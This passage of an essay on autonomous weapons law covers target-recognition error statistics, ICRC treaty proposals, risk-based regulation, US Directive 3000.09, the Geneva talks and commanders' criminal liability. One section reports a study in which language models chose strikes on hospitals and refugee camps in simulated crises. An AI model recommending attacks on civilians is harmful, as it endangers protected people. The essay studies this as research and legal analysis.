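| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

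In the first section's test, the program recommended none of 100 ordinary buildings at a threshold of 0.99. That result is consistent with an error rate of almost 3%. At that rate, the program would put nearly 1,500 ordinary buildings on the list in a city with 50,000 of them.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 images show only 15 different lorries, and the program gets all the images of a given lorry either right or wrong, the testers have in effect run only 15 trials. The true error rate could then be as high as 18%.

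An average error rate can hide a setting in which the program fails. Four terrains, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations. If the program made no mistakes in 23 of them but was wrong 24% of the time at night in snow-covered mountains, its average error rate across equal numbers of trials would be 1%. To rule out a 1% error rate in each combination, the testers would need about 7,200 trials without a mistake. They could test fewer combinations if the army agreed not to use the program in the rest.

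Suppliers can also pass a test by submitting many versions of a program. If a company submits ten versions with a true error rate of 1%, and each is tested on a fresh set of 300 lorries, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will make no errors. A reviewer who sees only that result will think the program is better than it is. The reviewer should therefore ask how many versions the company tested, and test the chosen one again on new cases.

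### Language models that chose civilian targets

Besides mistaken identity, a reviewer has to look for recommendations to strike something the system has correctly identified as civilian. *Red Lines and Grey Zones*, the assessment of language models mentioned earlier, measured how often this happened in simulated crises. In it, Toby Drinkall of the University of Oxford tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1.

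In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model went through 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* gives these results:

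| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, based on the average of three historical attacks. The strikes the models chose averaged 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped early would have missed the worst behaviour.

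Thirty simulations per model is a small sample. The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA and Gemini. A model that chose no civilian strikes in 30 simulations could still have a true rate of almost one simulation in ten.

How testers count errors matters as much as how many simulations they run. In each simulation, six countries take three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in total, so LLaMA's average of 3.47 civilian strikes was about 1.4% of its actions. A supplier could accurately say that the model chose something other than a civilian strike 98.6% of the time, and a reviewer could just as accurately say that it attacked civilians in two simulations out of three.

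The models are old by the standards of late 2026, none was a military version, and the study did not compare them with human officers. Drinkall also acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a current military system would recommend an unlawful attack. They do show a kind of failure that a confidence threshold cannot prevent. The list described the refugee camp as a refugee camp, so a model that chose to strike it had not misidentified anything.

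### The ICRC's position on doubt

The ICRC rejects programming an AWS to resolve doubt about people. Its paper argues that deciding whether someone is a civilian requires judgements about context that "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values" in a target profile. It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A sensor would record the same theft whatever his motive, but he keeps his protection if he means to sell the weapons for himself and may be taking a direct part in hostilities if he is helping the enemy.

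In cases of doubt, the paper calls for an assessment of whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack". It does not define "sufficient", so it leaves open the same question as the drafters of AP I did. It is clearer about when the assessment must take place. Once someone activates an AWS, nobody chooses its individual targets, so the ICRC thinks the user must make sure beforehand that every strike it might carry out will be lawful. The user therefore has to resolve doubt about vehicles and people before anyone has seen them.

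The ICRC's solution is to keep these weapons away from most doubtful targets. It wants a treaty that would:

- ban AWS that are designed or used to attack people;
- ban AWS whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- restrict other AWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars, in places without civilians;
- limit how long, how widely and how often they can strike, and require a person to supervise them and be able to intervene.

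Under these rules, an AWS could not attack the warehouse near the railway, because the warehouse is a military target only if the enemy uses it as a store. An AWS that targets tanks would still need a threshold for how closely an object must match its profile. The ICRC regards reliability and accuracy as critical but does not propose a figure for either.

### Regulating by risk

The proposed ban on weapons that nobody can "sufficiently" predict also needs a cut-off. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that predictability is a matter of degree. They propose deciding which AWS to ban, restrict or allow by setting thresholds for risk, in these steps:

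1. Estimate the risk from the hazard (such as the weapon's autonomy and payload), the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and safeguards such as remote deactivation.
2. Place the weapon on a grid that combines the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood, and read off a rating of negligible, low, high or extreme.
3. Adjust the rating for the strength of the evidence. A low estimate based on weak evidence could count the same as a higher one based on strong evidence.
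4. Compare the result with how much risk the international community is willing to accept.

The third step would be useful for targeting systems because it would prevent a supplier with 30 error-free trials from getting the same rating as one with 3,000.

In the version of the grid that Blanchard and colleagues use as an illustration, major harm with a likelihood of up to 20% counts as a low risk. A weapon with a 19% chance of causing major harm would get the same rating as one with a 1% chance, but at 21% its rating would jump to high. They describe the grid as a starting point and discuss replacing its bands with a continuous scale. That would remove the jump, but regulators would still have to decide at what point on the scale a risk becomes unacceptable.

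For the last step, they suggest a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* × *W*ₓ) / (*C* × *W*ᵧ)

Here *I* is how seriously the weapon interferes with a legal principle such as distinction, *C* is how important the weapon is for a competing interest such as national security, and *W*ₓ and *W*ᵧ are the general weights of the principle and the interest. A higher result favours protecting the principle. If the two weights are equal and states score the interference at 4 and the weapon's importance at 2, the result is 2, which favours restricting the weapon. If one state instead scores the weapon's importance at 8, the result falls to 0.5, which favours allowing it.

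Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers to legal principles because there is no consensus on the risks and the numbers could seem arbitrary. They also acknowledge that different regulators could rate the same weapon differently, and that it is hard to define the community whose tolerance for risk should count. A government that makes AWS may accept more risk than people living where it will use them. Another objection is that distinction is a legal duty that a state may not trade for deterrence. The proposal can avoid this objection if states use it only to decide which weapons to permit and still apply the law in full to each attack.

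### American policy and the talks in Geneva

The main American policy on AWS is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not set a maximum error rate. The department says that it requires extensive testing of all weapons and that senior officials must review any non-exempt AWS before it is developed or deployed. Lawfare notes that the directive does not ban any type of weapon, contrary to a common belief.

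The department can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through it. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide developers through the process. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light".

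On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the order to rewrite the directive. Just Security reports a 90-day deadline, which fell in early September. There has been no reliable public report that the Pentagon has issued the new version, so it is unclear whether the senior review will survive.

International talks on AWS take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties make decisions by consensus. In 2019 the parties affirmed that IHL applies to these weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted states to conclude a legally binding agreement on AWS by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules.

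The conference ended on 21 November without agreement on that proposal. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from arms producers such as the United States and Russia left it unclear whether any future measures would be binding. Most countries supported working towards a treaty, according to campaigners, but under the consensus rule one objection can block an agreement.

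No state is publicly known to have proposed a minimum probability that an AWS's target is lawful, or a maximum rate of misidentification. One of the many papers that governments have submitted since the talks began could contain such a proposal.

States have accepted numerical limits on how often other weapons may fail. The 1996 rules on mines under the same convention require that no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines delivered remotely, for example by aircraft or artillery, fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine. Engineers can check these limits by laying mines on a test range and counting the failures. They could also test how often an AWS mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, so a treaty could limit that error rate. A limit on mistakes about whether a man is a fighter would be much harder to write, because testers often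 cannot establish the right answer.

### Knowing about errors and intending them

Suppose a commander uses a system knowing that about one in ten of its targets will be a civilian, and it kills a civilian. Whether the commander has committed a war crime depends on the state of mind the court requires.

| Approach | What the court asks | A known 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Article 30 of the Rome Statute | Did the commander mean to cause the result, or know that it would happen in the ordinary course of events? | Not enough for a single strike, but arguable for a large campaign |
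| Recklessness, in the Yugoslavia tribunal's cases | Did the commander knowingly accept the risk of attacking civilians? | Could be enough if it was unreasonable to believe that the target was lawful |
| Honest mistake | Did the commander believe that the target was lawful? | Usually a defence under the Rome Statute, but the tribunal's test also asks whether the belief was reasonable |

Article 30 applies unless another rule provides otherwise. In 2014 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges interpreted its phrase "in the ordinary course of events" as requiring virtual certainty. A commander who thinks a target is 90% likely to be a fighter sees a 10% chance that the target is a civilian, which is far below virtual certainty. The crime of attacking civilians also requires the attacker to direct the attack at them intentionally, and this commander will normally intend to attack a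 fighter.

The answer is less obvious for a campaign. If the commander approves 100 strikes and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful death is above 99.99%. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was virtually certain that civilians would die, as with the 1,000 strikes discussed in the previous section. The defence could reply that each strike was a separate attack and that the commander did not know that any particular target was a civilian. The ICRC's view that an attack occurs each time an AWS selects and engages a target would support the defence, although the ICRC takes this view to ensure that every strike complies with the law.

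The Yugoslavia tribunal used a broader standard. AP I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury, and the judges in *Galić* held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence. A reckless attacker accepts the possibility that civilians will be hit without being certain of it. Prosecutors also had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the target to be a combatant, so knowing about a 10% error rate does not automatically make a commander reckless. The case against the commander would be stronger if the error rate were 40%, or if a quick check would have caught most of the mistakes.

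The tribunal also dealt with a weapon that its users knew was inaccurate. In May 1995 Milan Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb region in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people. From where they were fired, the rockets could miss by about a kilometre, and they scattered bomblets over a wide area. The judges found that the rockets could not hit specific targets and that Martić had wilfully attacked civilians. This case is much more extreme than one involving a system that is right nine times out of ten, but it shows that judges can infer intent from a decision to use an inaccurate weapon in a crowded city.

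A commander may also be wrong about the error rate. If a supplier reports a rate of 2% and the true rate is 30%, a commander who reasonably trusts the report has made an honest mistake. Under the Rome Statute, even an unreasonable mistake is a defence if it means the commander lacked the required intent or knowledge. This gives commanders a reason not to ask for test results, since those who never see them may be harder to convict. Requiring commanders to acknowledge the error rate in writing before using a system would make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

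### Wood and Bo on accepted risk

Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics of autonomous weapon systems misunderstand distinction. The rule forbids attackers from making civilians the object of an attack and from attacking indiscriminately. It does not require that a weapon never hit the wrong target. In Wood's example, an autonomous anti-tank weapon might attack some civilian construction vehicles because they resemble tanks. Whether its use is lawful depends on how many such vehicles are likely to be in the area, whether a more discriminating weapon is available, and whether the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

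The ICRC would judge a similar case more strictly. It says in its paper that activating an AWS against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. Suppose an anti-tank weapon mistakes one bulldozer in five for a tank, and there are ten bulldozers near an enemy tank column. Wood would weigh the two expected mistakes against the value of destroying the column, but on the ICRC's view the attack would be unlawful regardless of that value.

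Wood is right that a mistake does not by itself prove a breach of distinction, since the law also accepts reasonable mistakes by soldiers. But weighing the bulldozers against the tanks treats the bulldozers as bystanders, when the weapon would select and attack them as targets. The sliding scale raised the same problem, and the same remedy would help. If most of the objects a weapon is likely to select are civilian, no military advantage should make its use lawful.

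Wood also relies on the Rendulic rule, which comes from a trial of German generals at Nuremberg. Under this rule, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. This protects a commander whose system fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. It offers less protection when test results had already shown the problem, because those results were part of the available information. The same applies to a planner who ignores warnings about old data, as officials reportedly did before the strike in Minab.

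In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021), Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, examined whether the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians covers commanders who accept the risk that an autonomous weapon system (AWS) will kill civilians. Few commanders will activate an AWS because they want it to kill civilians, but more will activate one knowing that it might. If the crime requires virtual certainty, a court could acquit a commander who accepted a 30% error rate for a minor military gain.

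The two arguments are partly compatible, because Wood mainly discusses which attacks the law forbids and Bo discusses whom courts can punish. They differ when an army knows a system's error rate in advance. On Wood's approach, that knowledge is a reason to choose the time and place of an attack more carefully, while on Bo's it can also be evidence of guilt. Bo's concern is strongest at the International Criminal Court. National courts that apply the grave breaches in AP I could follow *Galić* and convict for recklessness.

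### Other people and the state

Prosecutors would struggle to convict the other people involved. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander should have known about. But a machine cannot commit a crime, so this rule applies only if a human subordinate committed one. A person who helps with a crime is guilty only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who sets *t* at 0.80 to reduce missed targets has no such purpose, and even one who conceals bad test results may only want to keep a contract.

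Article 91 of AP I makes a party to a conflict liable to pay compensation, if the case demands it, for violations by its armed forces. This liability does not require a guilty mind, and a state could breach the duty to verify targets even if no individual committed a crime. The state could still deny liability by arguing that its forces took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake.

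States sometimes pay compensation without admitting that they broke the law. In 1996, almost eight years after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without accepting legal liability. A ministry that sets a threshold can estimate how many wrongful deaths to expect, so it could promise compensation in advance. Victims would not have to prove recklessness, but they would still need the army to admit that it had struck them.
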